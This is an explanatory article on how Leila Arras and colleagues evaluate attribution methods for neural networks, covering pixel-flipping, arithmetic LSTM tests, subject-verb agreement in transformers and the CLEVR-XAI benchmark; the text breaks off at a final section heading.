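# Leila Arras on how explanation methods for neural networks should be evaluated

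## Attribution methods, the usual tests of them and Arras's objection

When a neural network labels a photograph or judges the tone of a sentence, its answer does not show which part of the input decided it. An attribution method is a procedure for finding this out by giving each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a number) a score for its contribution to that one prediction. Researchers call this score the part's relevance, and they usually display the scores as a heatmap, with colours laid over the image or text. Many attribution methods exist, they often disagree about the same prediction, and the field has no settled way of deciding which to believe.

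Leila Arras, a doctoral researcher at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, has worked on this problem since 2016. Her group helped create one of the best-known attribution methods in 2015, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Arras was not an author of that first paper, but she co-wrote the method's extension to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. *Leila Arras*, a profile page from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute whose graduate school she attends, also credits her with new ways of measuring explanations. Her central claim is that attribution methods should be tested on tasks whose right explanation is known in advance. She makes this claim only in co-written papers, which don't distinguish her view from her co-authors'.

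### Why a heatmap is hard to judge

In a linear model, the right attribution is easy to state. If the model multiplies two inputs, 3 and 4, by the weights 2 and −1 and adds the results, the first input contributes 6, the second contributes −4, and the score is 2. Samek, Arras and colleagues start from this case in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They say an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it picks out the features the model actually used. A deep network's score doesn't come as a simple sum of contributions from each input. Even in the function x times y, neither input contributes anything without the other, so a method needs a convention for dividing the result between them.

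Looking at the heatmap does not reveal whether the convention worked. Suppose a network labels a photograph "horse" and the heatmap highlights a corner of the picture instead of the animal. The attribution method may have failed, or the network may really use the corner. Samek and colleagues describe a competition-winning model that did so, recognising horses by a copyright tag. Anyone who dismissed its strange heatmap would have rejected a correct explanation, and a heatmap centred on the horse would have been wrong even though it looked right.

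Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) state in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that errors of the model are hard to separate from errors of the attribution method. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) similarly warn in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* that explanations can only be "as good" as the network they explain.

### Four ways of assigning relevance

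Gradient×Input multiplies each input value by the prediction's sensitivity to it, meaning how fast the score changes when the value changes slightly. Occlusion blanks out one part of the input and takes the resulting fall in the score as that part's relevance. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, sums the sensitivities along a straight path from a chosen baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input. It then multiplies the sum for each input value by the difference between that value in the real input and in the baseline.

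These procedures can disagree on a function with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Gradient×Input gives x no relevance, although only x could have produced the output. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, both using a baseline of zero, give x a relevance of 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) presented in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backward from the prediction. The network first processes the input as usual. LRP then takes the prediction score as the relevance of the output neuron and splits it among the neurons one layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron whose relevance is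 8, they receive 6 and 2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from each of them. In symbols, with zᵢⱼ for the contribution of neuron i to neuron j:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The split repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels or words. Each neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same in every layer, and the relevances of the input add up to the prediction score. This conservation property holds only approximately in practice, because the network's biases (its constant terms) absorb some relevance.

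Contributions can also be negative, and the plain rule can then produce very large relevances of opposite sign. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a relevance of 8 turns into shares of 240 and −232. Arras, Horn and colleagues, who first applied LRP to language, therefore add a small stabilising number to the denominator in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016). Another variant counts only positive contributions. In recurrent networks, one neuron often acts as a gate that multiplies the signal from another, and in 2017 Arras and her co-authors passed all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and someone has to choose among them. Conservation is little help in choosing, because even a procedure that assigned the whole score to the top-left pixel would conserve it.

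### Pixel-flipping

The most common test of a heatmap is to alter the parts of the input it marks as most relevant and see how the prediction changes. Researchers call this a perturbation test or, for images, pixel-flipping. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) generalised an earlier version for black-and-white pixels to colour photographs.

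They divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by relevance. They overwrite the top square with random colours, run the network again and record how far the score for the original class has dropped. They then do the same with the next square, and continue for 100 steps, by which point noise covers 15.7% of the image. If the heatmap is good, the score should fall sharply in the early steps. Each method's result is the average drop over all steps and images, which they compare with the drop from overwriting squares in random order. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP produced larger drops than the two older methods they tried. One of these was sensitivity analysis, which is related to Gradient×Input but uses only the size of the gradient.

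Arras and colleagues applied the idea to text in the 2016 paper. They trained a network to sort newsgroup posts by topic, then deleted words in order of relevance by setting their numerical representations to zero. Accuracy fell faster when they ranked the words with LRP than with sensitivity analysis. In posts the network had misclassified, deleting the words with the lowest LRP relevance for the true topic raised accuracy. They took these results as evidence that LRP gives the better explanations.

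Four years later, in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) gave reasons for distrusting such evidence. Pixel-flipping makes every image less like the training data. A landscape with squares of coloured noise in it resembles nothing the network trained on, and the network's output on such images can be erratic. The score may drop because the squares held the evidence or because the picture has become strange, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same worry in 2017. There was also a hint of the problem in the original experiment, where sensitivity analysis did worse than random order on one of the three collections. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the photographs lying outside the data on which the classifier had trained.

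The second objection from Arras and her co-authors is that pixel-flipping measures how the decision changes when the input is damaged, whereas an explanation is supposed to account for the current decision. I don't think either objection is enough to conclude that pixel-flipping ranks methods wrongly.

 Neither point shows that; what they establish is that a large drop in the score has more than one possible cause.

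### Object localization and inspection by eye

Another test, which doesn't alter the image, uses the boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects in many photograph collections. Researchers check whether the relevance falls inside them. In one version, they keep only the pixels whose relevance is above some threshold and measure how well those pixels overlap with the box. In another, called the pointing game, they check only whether the most relevant pixel lies on the object.

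Arras and colleagues object that a classifier may rightly use the background. Image classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach and can report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape, so they clearly rely partly on grass. A faithful heatmap would then assign relevance to the grass and score lower as a result. The overlap measure also rewards heatmaps that fill the whole object, though a network may need only part of it. In the pointing game, a method that always picks the centre of the picture does well because photographers tend to put things there. Samek and colleagues had already cautioned in 2015 that a heatmap is not an outline of the object. For example, the missing strokes on the left help distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8, but there is no ink there to highlight.

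Another test is inspection by eye, in which researchers print a few inputs beside their heatmaps and readers judge whether the highlighted parts make sense. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, list several works that relied solely on a few selected heatmaps, including the Integrated Gradients paper. A few chosen examples prove little about the thousands not shown. Readers also judge heatmaps by their own idea of what ought to matter, which can mislead them, as in the horse example.

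Arras's own papers print examples as well as measurements. The 2017 sentiment paper shows 21 sentences from film reviews. In a "very negative" one, LRP marks "thrilling" as evidence against that label, while sensitivity analysis simply gives the word a high score. Most people will prefer the LRP heatmap because they know what "thrilling" means, but the network chose the right one of five sentiment classes only 46.3% of the time, so it is far from obvious that it treated the word as they would. According to the 2020 paper, human judgments help to show whether explanations are useful to people but cannot replace systematic measurement.

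### The same model, the same data, a known answer

Arras, Osman and Samek conclude from these objections that a test should examine the model people want explained, unaltered, on the same kind of data it was trained on, and in a task where the relevant parts of the input are known. Pixel-flipping keeps the model but changes the data. Tests that scramble the model's weights or retrain it change the model. Localization on photographs changes neither, but the background may contain clues to the answer that nobody has controlled for.

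To solve this, they build tasks for which they know which parts of the input a correct explanation should pick out. These parts are the ground truth. The 2019 task was arithmetic on short sequences of numbers. In the 2020 paper, the network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes on a plain grey surface. Whoever generates both the picture and the question knows, as Samek says in BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations*, "exactly what the model has to look at". This establishes what a network needs in order to answer, but one must still assume that a network which answers correctly has used it.

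Sundararajan and colleagues had seen most of the same problems. They found no empirical test that could distinguish a bad method from a bad model or from the side effects of altered data, so they proposed axioms that any attribution method should satisfy. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical attributions, even if their internal structures differ. LRP violates this axiom, but whether that counts against LRP depends on whether one accepts the axiom, and Samek, Arras and colleagues observe that the field has no commonly accepted set of axioms.

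Agreed axioms do not always settle which attribution is right. When a function returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while a rival method from economics splits it equally between them. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". A task with a known answer at least makes it possible to show that a method is wrong.

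The 2020 paper allows that perturbation and localization tests might be justified where no ground truth exists, which is the case in most real uses. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, still present perturbation as a common way to evaluate attributions, alongside tasks with annotated answers. They also note that methods such as Integrated Gradients have settings, especially the baseline, that users have no criterion for choosing without a known answer.

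### Two scores

The 2020 paper defines two measures, each ranging from 0 to 1, for comparing a heatmap with the ground truth. Both are applied after the heatmap is reduced to one non-negative value per pixel.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all positive relevance that falls inside the ground truth. If a heatmap contains 200 units of positive relevance and 170 of them lie on the right object, the score is 0.85. A heatmap that spread its relevance evenly over an image of 10,000 pixels would score 0.01 for an object that covers 100 pixels. Relevance rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels' relevance scores. For the same object, it is the share of the 100 highest-scored pixels that lie on the object, so if 72 do, the score is 0.72.

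Mass accuracy is more sensitive to stray pixels than rank accuracy. In the example, a single background pixel with a relevance of 200 would lower the mass accuracy from 0.85 to 0.425, but the rank accuracy by at most 0.01. Arras and colleagues designed both measures so that a heatmap need not match the object's outline, but a perfect rank accuracy still requires every pixel of the object to rank above every pixel outside it. If a network recognised a cube from one edge, a faithful heatmap could therefore have a rank accuracy below 1, even though its mass accuracy would be 1.

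## Tests with known answers on number sequences and sentences

Before they turned to images, Arras and colleagues built a simpler test using arithmetic. In 2019 they trained networks to read a sequence of numbers and add or subtract two of them, so the right explanation was known to be those two numbers. In 2025 Arras applied the same idea to real sentences, where the known answer is the noun that a verb has to agree with. Methods that do well on the number test do not always do well on the sentence test.

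### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Each step of the sequence has an upper and a lower slot, one of which is always zero. The network has to ignore the numbers in the lower slot and use the two in the upper slot. A short example for subtraction:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper slot | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lower slot | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

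The correct output is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. A correct explanation gives step 3 a relevance of 0.7, step 6 a relevance of −0.9 and every other step zero. An older version of this task used separate markers to indicate the two numbers. Arras and her co-authors removed them because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get.

The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that stores information in memory cells and uses gates to control what enters, stays in and leaves them. Each network had one memory cell and 17 adjustable parameters. Only about half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached a good solution, and Arras and her co-authors kept 50 accurate networks for each task. They trained the networks on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and computed the explanations on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

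For each attribution method, they measured how closely the relevance of each of the two numbers correlated with the number itself. They also measured what share of the total absolute relevance fell on the two correct steps, and checked that the relevances added up to the output. Correlation alone would miss an error of scale, since relevances ten times too large still correlate perfectly.

On addition, four methods were almost perfect: Gradient×Input, occlusion, LRP with one particular rule for gates, and contextual decomposition. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits the values inside the network into a part due to one chosen input and a part due to all the others. Addition is easier than subtraction because the order of the two numbers does not matter. For subtraction, the network has to store which number came first, and only Gradient×Input and that version of LRP still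 gave the right answer. The table shows the subtraction results and, in the last column, the scores from a second experiment, which used film reviews.

| Method | Correlation with first number (%) | Correlation with second number (%) | Relevance on the right steps (%) | Word-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 | 97 |
| Gradient×Input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 | 66 |
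| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 | 92 |
| LRP, equal split | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 | −3 |
| LRP, proportional split | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 | 15 |

The proportional version of LRP did no better than spreading relevance evenly over the 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% of it on the right two. Occlusion did only somewhat better, at 25%.

Arras and colleagues tentatively explain two of the failures. Occlusion replaces a number with zero, but in training the network always saw exactly two numbers in the upper slot, so its output may be unreliable when one is missing. They raise the same objection to pixel-flipping. Contextual decomposition approximates the network's curved functions with straight lines, which may be inaccurate where a gate is almost fully open or closed.

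### The signal-take-all rule

The three versions of LRP in the table differ only in how they split relevance between a gate, whose value lies between 0 and 1, and the signal it multiplies. Suppose the gate is 0.9, the signal is 0.3 and their product has a relevance of 6. Signal-take-all, the rule from 2017, gives all 6 to the signal. The equal split gives 3 to each. The proportional split gives 4.5 to the gate and 1.5 to the signal, because 0.9 is three times 0.3.

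Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, justify the signal-take-all rule in two ways. First, the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. The second argument is mathematical and starts from the nearest point at which the product of gate and signal would be zero. A gate of this kind can approach zero but never reach it, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate keeps its current value. Moving from there to the actual values changes only the signal, so the signal gets the credit. This argument is exact only if the signal passes through a simpler function than the one in a standard LSTM.

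The arithmetic task also makes the problem with the other two rules easy to see. One gate multiplies the stored memory at every step, and the gate's value depends partly on the number at that step. A rule that gives this gate a share of the relevance therefore passes some relevance to numbers that the network only had to skip.

### Deleting words from film reviews

The same 2019 paper contains a perturbation test, so readers can compare the two kinds of evidence. The network was a larger LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five sentiment classes. Arras and her co-authors took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. They deleted one, two or three words, in order of relevance, from the sentences the network had classified correctly and recorded how far accuracy fell. They set the scale so that deleting random words scores 0 and a form of occlusion that measures the change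 in the predicted probability scores 100.

On the film reviews, contextual decomposition scored 92 and ordinary occlusion 96, although both had failed at subtraction. Gradient×Input, which had passed, scored only 66. A researcher with only the arithmetic results would have dropped two methods that did well on the film reviews. Signal-take-all LRP did well on both tasks, scoring 97 on the reviews. It is the authors' own rule, but they had little room to favour it in the arithmetic task because the right answer was fixed in advance.

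The comparison cannot show whether the word-removal test was misleading, because the two tests were run on different networks. The film-review network was much larger than the arithmetic one and did a different job, so the quality of the methods may differ between the two. Occlusion may work better on sentences. The collection of reviews includes labelled fragments of sentences as well as whole ones, and a network trained on such material may be less affected by a missing word than the arithmetic network is by a missing number. But occlusion's 96 is weak evidence in its favour, because occlusion chooses words by deleting them and measuring the change in output, which is almost what the test then measures. Separating the effect of the test from that of the network would require running both tests on the same network.

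### Where the successful rule fails

Arras and colleagues call success on the arithmetic task "necessary (though not sufficient)" for trusting a method on harder problems. It is easy to accept that success is not sufficient, but less certain that it is necessary, given how well occlusion and contextual decomposition did on the reviews. The companion chapter makes the more cautious claim that a method that fails on such a small network is "generally a less suited method".

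The chapter also reports that signal-take-all LRP gets worse at the arithmetic task when the LSTM has more memory cells. The authors suspect that larger networks store the values of the numbers partly in their gates, so a rule that assigns no relevance to gates misses part of the explanation. They note that the same thing can happen with a single cell if the numbers are all positive. The near-perfect scores thus depend partly on using a small network and numbers that aren't all positive, because the rule's assumption about gates can fail otherwise.

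The signal-take-all rule fails in another experiment in the chapter. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only if it has first picked up an object called the Moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward from the record of a game, and the authors used LRP to find the events responsible. The signal-take-all rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the Moneybag. The reason seems clear, since the rule gives no relevance to gates, and the network had learned to use the Moneybag to open a gate that let it count coins. The equal and proportional splits, which had failed the arithmetic task, both detected the Moneybag. The chapter illustrates these results with individual games and does not give an error rate, and the LSTM was a modified one with fewer gates.

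The Moneybag case raises a wider difficulty, since one can know the answer to a task without knowing how a network arrives at it. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand so that their workings were also known. Two of them solved the same task, detecting whether a string contains certain letters in a certain order, such as an a somewhere before a b. One counted letters and the other moved through a fixed set of states. They classified every string identically, but their heatmaps were very different. For the string "acb", the answer depends on the a and the b. On the counting network, Gradient×Input marked both, while signal-take-all LRP marked only the b. On the other network, both methods marked only the b.

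Hao counts it as an error when a heatmap leaves out the *a*, since the answer would change without it. But Hao also attributes LRP's result on the counting network to the fact that the network adds to the decisive counter when it reads the *b*, not the *a*. Whether the heatmap is wrong then depends on whether an explanation should show what the answer depends on or where in the computation it arose. In the arithmetic task the two are the same, at least in a network with one cell.

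Hao found another failure that could hardly have appeared in Arras's test. One hand-built network decided whether a string had more a's than b's by counting up and down. Whenever the count returned to zero partway through, LRP gave no relevance to anything before that point, so in "aabbb" only the last b received any. Two numbers drawn at random are almost never equal, so the subtraction network's memory almost never returns to zero.

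### Finding the subject of a verb

The 2025 test uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models, instead of small LSTMs. Each position in the text draws information from other positions, in amounts set by attention weights that a transformer computes for each input. Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, give the example "A report about the Impressionists has". A model that relied on the nearest noun would rate "have" as more likely than "has". If it rates "has" as more likely, it has presumably used "report", so that word is the ground truth.

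The quantity to explain is the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, and the authors kept only the sentences in which the model gave the correct form the higher score. They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 predict the next word from the preceding ones. All six are small by present standards; the largest has three billion parameters.

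Three of the methods split the prediction score into contributions:

- **LRP**, in its version for transformers, treats the attention weights as constants. This amounts to the signal-take-all rule, with the attention weight as the gate.
- **AttnLRP**, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance to the attention weights and traces it back to the words that determined them. This is close to the equal split that did so badly at arithmetic.
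- **ALTI-Logit**, from Ferrando and colleagues, computes how much each position adds to the score in each layer and then divides that amount among the original words. If two positions add 10 and 4, and a word makes up half of what the first contains and a quarter of the second, the word receives 5 + 1 = 6.

The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over all sentences. A sentence scores 1 if its subject has the highest relevance of all the words, 1/2 if it has the second highest, 1/3 if the third, and so on. Random relevances score fairly well on GPT-2 and Llama 3 because these models process only the text before the verb, which is often no longer than eight or nine tokens (words or pieces of words).

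| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

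No method is best on every model. ALTI-Logit is best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models, by wide margins. Plain sensitivity analysis is slightly ahead of AttnLRP on the smaller BERT model but close to random on Llama 3. Gradient×Input, one of the two methods that passed the subtraction test, is slightly below random on GPT-2 small.

Arras and her co-authors say they do not yet understand why the model families differ so much when most of their components are similar. Until someone does, anyone who wants to use these methods on a new model can't assume that results from another model will carry over. Someone choosing a method by its results on GPT-2 would have chosen ALTI-Logit for Llama 3, where AttnLRP ranks the subject first far more often.

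Relevance mass accuracy, the share of positive relevance that falls on the ground truth, is at most 0.41 for any method on any model, so even the best heatmaps place most of their positive relevance on words other than the subject. Some of this is probably due to flaws in the methods. On Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, ALTI-Logit gives high relevance to the marker that opens every text. But some of it may be correct. In "A report about the Impressionists", the word "A" also shows that the subject is singular, and a model could use it. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences from their evaluation for a similar reason, because words such as "many" revealed whether the subject was singular or plural. In the 2025 benchmark the ground truth is usually a single token, so a method that correctly reported the use of "A" would score lower.

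### Errors in the ground truth and in the measures

The ground truth can also be wrong. In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on subject-verb agreement, where it had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small. According to Arras and her co-authors, that benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. In "The teacher thinks the students from the village are late", it would have marked "teacher" as the evidence for "are", and a heatmap that correctly highlighted "students" would have scored lower. With the subjects corrected, ALTI-Logit scores 0.81 on the same model.

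The mistake seems to have changed the scores more than the ranking. Only three of the methods appear in both benchmarks, and on GPT-2 small their order is the same in each: ALTI-Logit, sensitivity analysis, then Gradient×Input, which is near random. The authors identified the subjects in their own data with an automatic parser, which makes mistakes. They expect these mistakes to have no noticeable effect on the comparison between methods, and the matching order lends this some support. The mistakes do, however, limit the precision of a score such as 0.81.

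One of their four measures, per-token accuracy, proved unsuitable. It counts a token as correct if the token belongs to the subject and has positive relevance, or lies outside the subject and has zero or negative relevance. Random relevances score 0.50. Gradient×Input scored between 0.50 and 0.61, and every other method scored below random, including those that found the subject most reliably. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure rests on the false assumption that relevance should change sign between the subject and the other words. They are probably right, because words like "A" can also support the correct verb form. But they rejected the measure after seeing the results, and even with a known answer they still had to judge which deviations from it count as errors.

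### Later comparisons

BIFOLD's profile of Arras lists the 2025 paper as the most recent, but other researchers have since examined some of the same methods. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that all existing versions of LRP for transformers, including AttnLRP, discard the relevance that belongs to a word's position. Transformers need a code for each word's position to keep track of word order, and some models add this code to the word's representation at the input. Bakish and colleagues prove that discarding the position's share of the relevance in these models breaks conservation, and they propose rules that preserve it. Their version did better than AttnLRP in perturbation tests on language models, including Llama 3, but it is an open question whether it would also find a verb's subject more often.

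*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes subject-verb agreement and arithmetic among its tests of how well methods identify the important components inside a language model, such as its attention heads. On agreement, Gradient×Input nearly matched Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP, scoring 1.21 against their 1.25 and 1.23 on one set of sentences. On addition it scored 0.14, against their 1.20 and 1.19. Arras had found the opposite, with Gradient×Input succeeding at arithmetic and failing at agreement. The results are compatible, because scoring a model's components differs from scoring its input words, and a language model doing sums is very different from an LSTM with 17 parameters. But together they make it hard to say that Gradient×Input is good at one kind of task and bad at another.

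## CLEVR-XAI, a test with known answers on images

In a picture, the object that a question asks about is the counterpart of a verb's subject. Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek built their image test on *CLEVR* (2017), a collection of computer-generated scenes and questions for diagnosing how well networks reason about images. *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, their paper from March 2020, presented around 40,000 questions. A later version added harder ones, and Arras's publication list dates the journal article to May 2022. The finished benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions that can involve several.

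### From a scene to a score

One example question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The software that generates the scene places three to ten objects at random on a plain grey surface and records each one's position, shape, size, colour and material. It also writes the question as a short program that selects the small objects, then the cyan ones among them, then the spheres, checks that exactly one object is left, and returns its material. Running the program on the record gives the answer and identifies the object. To find that object's pixels, Arras and colleagues render the scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for every object. The pixels in the sphere's assigned colour form the ground-truth mask.

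The network receives the picture at 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 pixels. A small object covers 189 of them on average, so evenly spread relevance would have a mass accuracy of only about 0.01. Scores for real heatmaps vary widely. The network correctly answered "metal" to a similar question, "What is the large cyan ball made of?" LRP's heatmap for that answer had a mass accuracy of 0.97, while the plain gradient's had 0.10.

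Classifying photographs is a weaker test of explanation methods, because there is usually one object to find, often large and near the middle. A classifier also detects much the same features whatever the label, and only its last layer turns them into a score for each class, so heatmaps for different labels can look alike. A method that marked whatever stood out would do well. In CLEVR-XAI, one question can be about the cyan sphere and the next about another object in the same picture, so the relevance has to shift from the sphere to that object.

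### Scores on the simple questions

The network was a Relation Network, which turns the image into a coarse grid of features and examines the grid cells in pairs, together with the question. Arras and colleagues trained it on the original CLEVR questions. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored only the heatmaps for those correct answers.

Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient backward through the network but discards negative signals. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the last layer of the network's image-processing part and enlarges it to the size of the image. "Gradient" refers to sensitivity analysis.

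The table gives mean relevance mass accuracy. In the last column, relevance on any object in the scene counts as correct. In the other columns, only relevance on the object the question asks about counts.

| Method | All simple questions | Colour questions | Very confident answers | Large targets | Any object counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, special rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
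| LRP, one rule throughout | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The last column shows why it matters that the question selects an object. A test that only separated objects from background would have rated Integrated Gradients and LRP about equally, since they put 97% and 96% of their relevance on objects. But Integrated Gradients puts only 71% on the right object, so about a quarter of its relevance goes to the wrong ones. LRP puts 85% on the right object.

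Much of the difference between methods' scores comes from small or partly hidden objects. When the target covers more than 1,000 pixels, Gradient scores 0.82, slightly more than Integrated Gradients. Scores generally rise for these larger targets, which Arras and colleagues take as a sign that the questions are easier for the network. But a larger target also contains more stray relevance, even if the questions are no easier.

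Object size also helps explain Grad-CAM's result. The image passes through four layers that each halve its width, which leaves a grid of about 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers about 330 pixels, more than the average small object. With large targets, Grad-CAM's relevance rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55. The authors attribute the result to the way Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, and both causes may contribute. Their ranking, with Guided Backpropagation well above Grad-CAM, contradicts the results of tests that scramble the model's weights.

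### Masks for complex questions

Complex questions make it less clear which objects should count. *CLEVR-XAI*, the dataset's web page, gives the example "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" The program for this question selects the shiny objects, then the spheres among them, checks that only one is left, collects the other objects of the same size and reports whether there are any.

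Arras and colleagues build three masks from the objects that these steps return. In their worked example, the narrowest mask contains only the small brown sphere, the one object the program has to identify uniquely. A wider mask adds the last set of objects the program found before answering, here a small grey cube, a small purple cylinder and a small cyan cube. The widest mask includes every object that any step returned, so it also contains a large purple cylinder, which is shiny but otherwise irrelevant to the answer.

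LRP scores 0.82, 0.84 and 0.91 from the narrowest mask to the widest, and Integrated Gradients scores 0.67, 0.70 and 0.87. The ranking of the methods hardly changes, although the gap between these two shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04. The comparison leaves out counting questions, on which the network was less accurate, and questions whose correct answer is that no such object exists. *Position* (2026), a paper about machine learning in general, recommends this use of several ground truths for one problem to compare the results.

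### How much the settings matter

Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 on the simple questions when the baseline is a uniform image in the average colour of the training pictures, which is close to the grey of the background. The score falls to 0.27 with the black baseline that the method's inventors used.

The likely reason is the method's last step, which multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a grey baseline, that difference is almost zero across the grey background, so the background gets almost no relevance regardless of how the network uses it. Some of the method's 0.97 in the last column therefore comes from the baseline. Arras and colleagues similarly expect that Gradient×Input would have scored higher if they had shifted the pixel values to put the background near zero.

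Other methods also depend on their settings. SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and little noise; with the settings its inventors suggest, it would have scored at least 0.10 lower. For LRP, the best rule counted only positive contributions. The plain rule with a stabilising number, which had worked on text and in LSTMs, performed "very poorly" when used in every layer. Each pixel also has separate relevances for red, green and blue, and the authors tried ten ways of combining them into one.

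Without masks, users have no score to guide these choices, and Arras and colleagues say an ideal method would have nothing to tune. They consider it an advantage that LRP and Guided Backpropagation need no baseline or noise level, but choosing the wrong rule ruined LRP's results here.

### Does the network look at the right object?

If the network answers correctly by using something other than the object in the question, a faithful heatmap will get a low score.

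The authors' main reply relies on the colour questions. Only the object itself shows its colour, so a network that reliably names the colour must have used the object. If it relied on other clues for shape, size or material, the heatmaps should fit the masks clearly better on colour questions than on the rest. They fit about equally well, with LRP scoring 0.87 compared with 0.85 and Integrated Gradients 0.70 compared with 0.71. As a check on the other questions, this is somewhat circular, because it uses heatmaps to test the masks that are supposed to test heatmaps. But the colour questions can also be used alone, and they give the same ranking except that SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation swap places.

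A network answering a question about an object's colour may use more than that object. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network has to rule out the other objects, so some relevance on a tiny blue sphere might faithfully reflect what the network used.

Scores also rise with the network's confidence. When the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, LRP's score rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Arras and colleagues suggest that when confidence is low, the network may not have singled out one object, in which case a good method should spread the relevance among the candidates. They leave open whether any method could reach 1.0.

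When the network answers wrongly, it may have looked at an object outside the mask. Asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, it answered "brown". Every method scored 0.0 against the ball's mask, and the authors conclude from the heatmaps that the network had looked at a small brown cylinder. They exclude wrong answers for this reason. A network that looks at the wrong object can still answer correctly by luck, especially about material, which has only two possible values, but such cases must be rare because 98.2% of the answers are correct.

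The authors also admit that the masks leave out shadows, although a shadow can reveal an object's shape. They preferred realistic lighting to a cleaner but more artificial picture, and write that in many cases there is probably "no perfect Ground Truth".

### Tuning, and a winner from the same group

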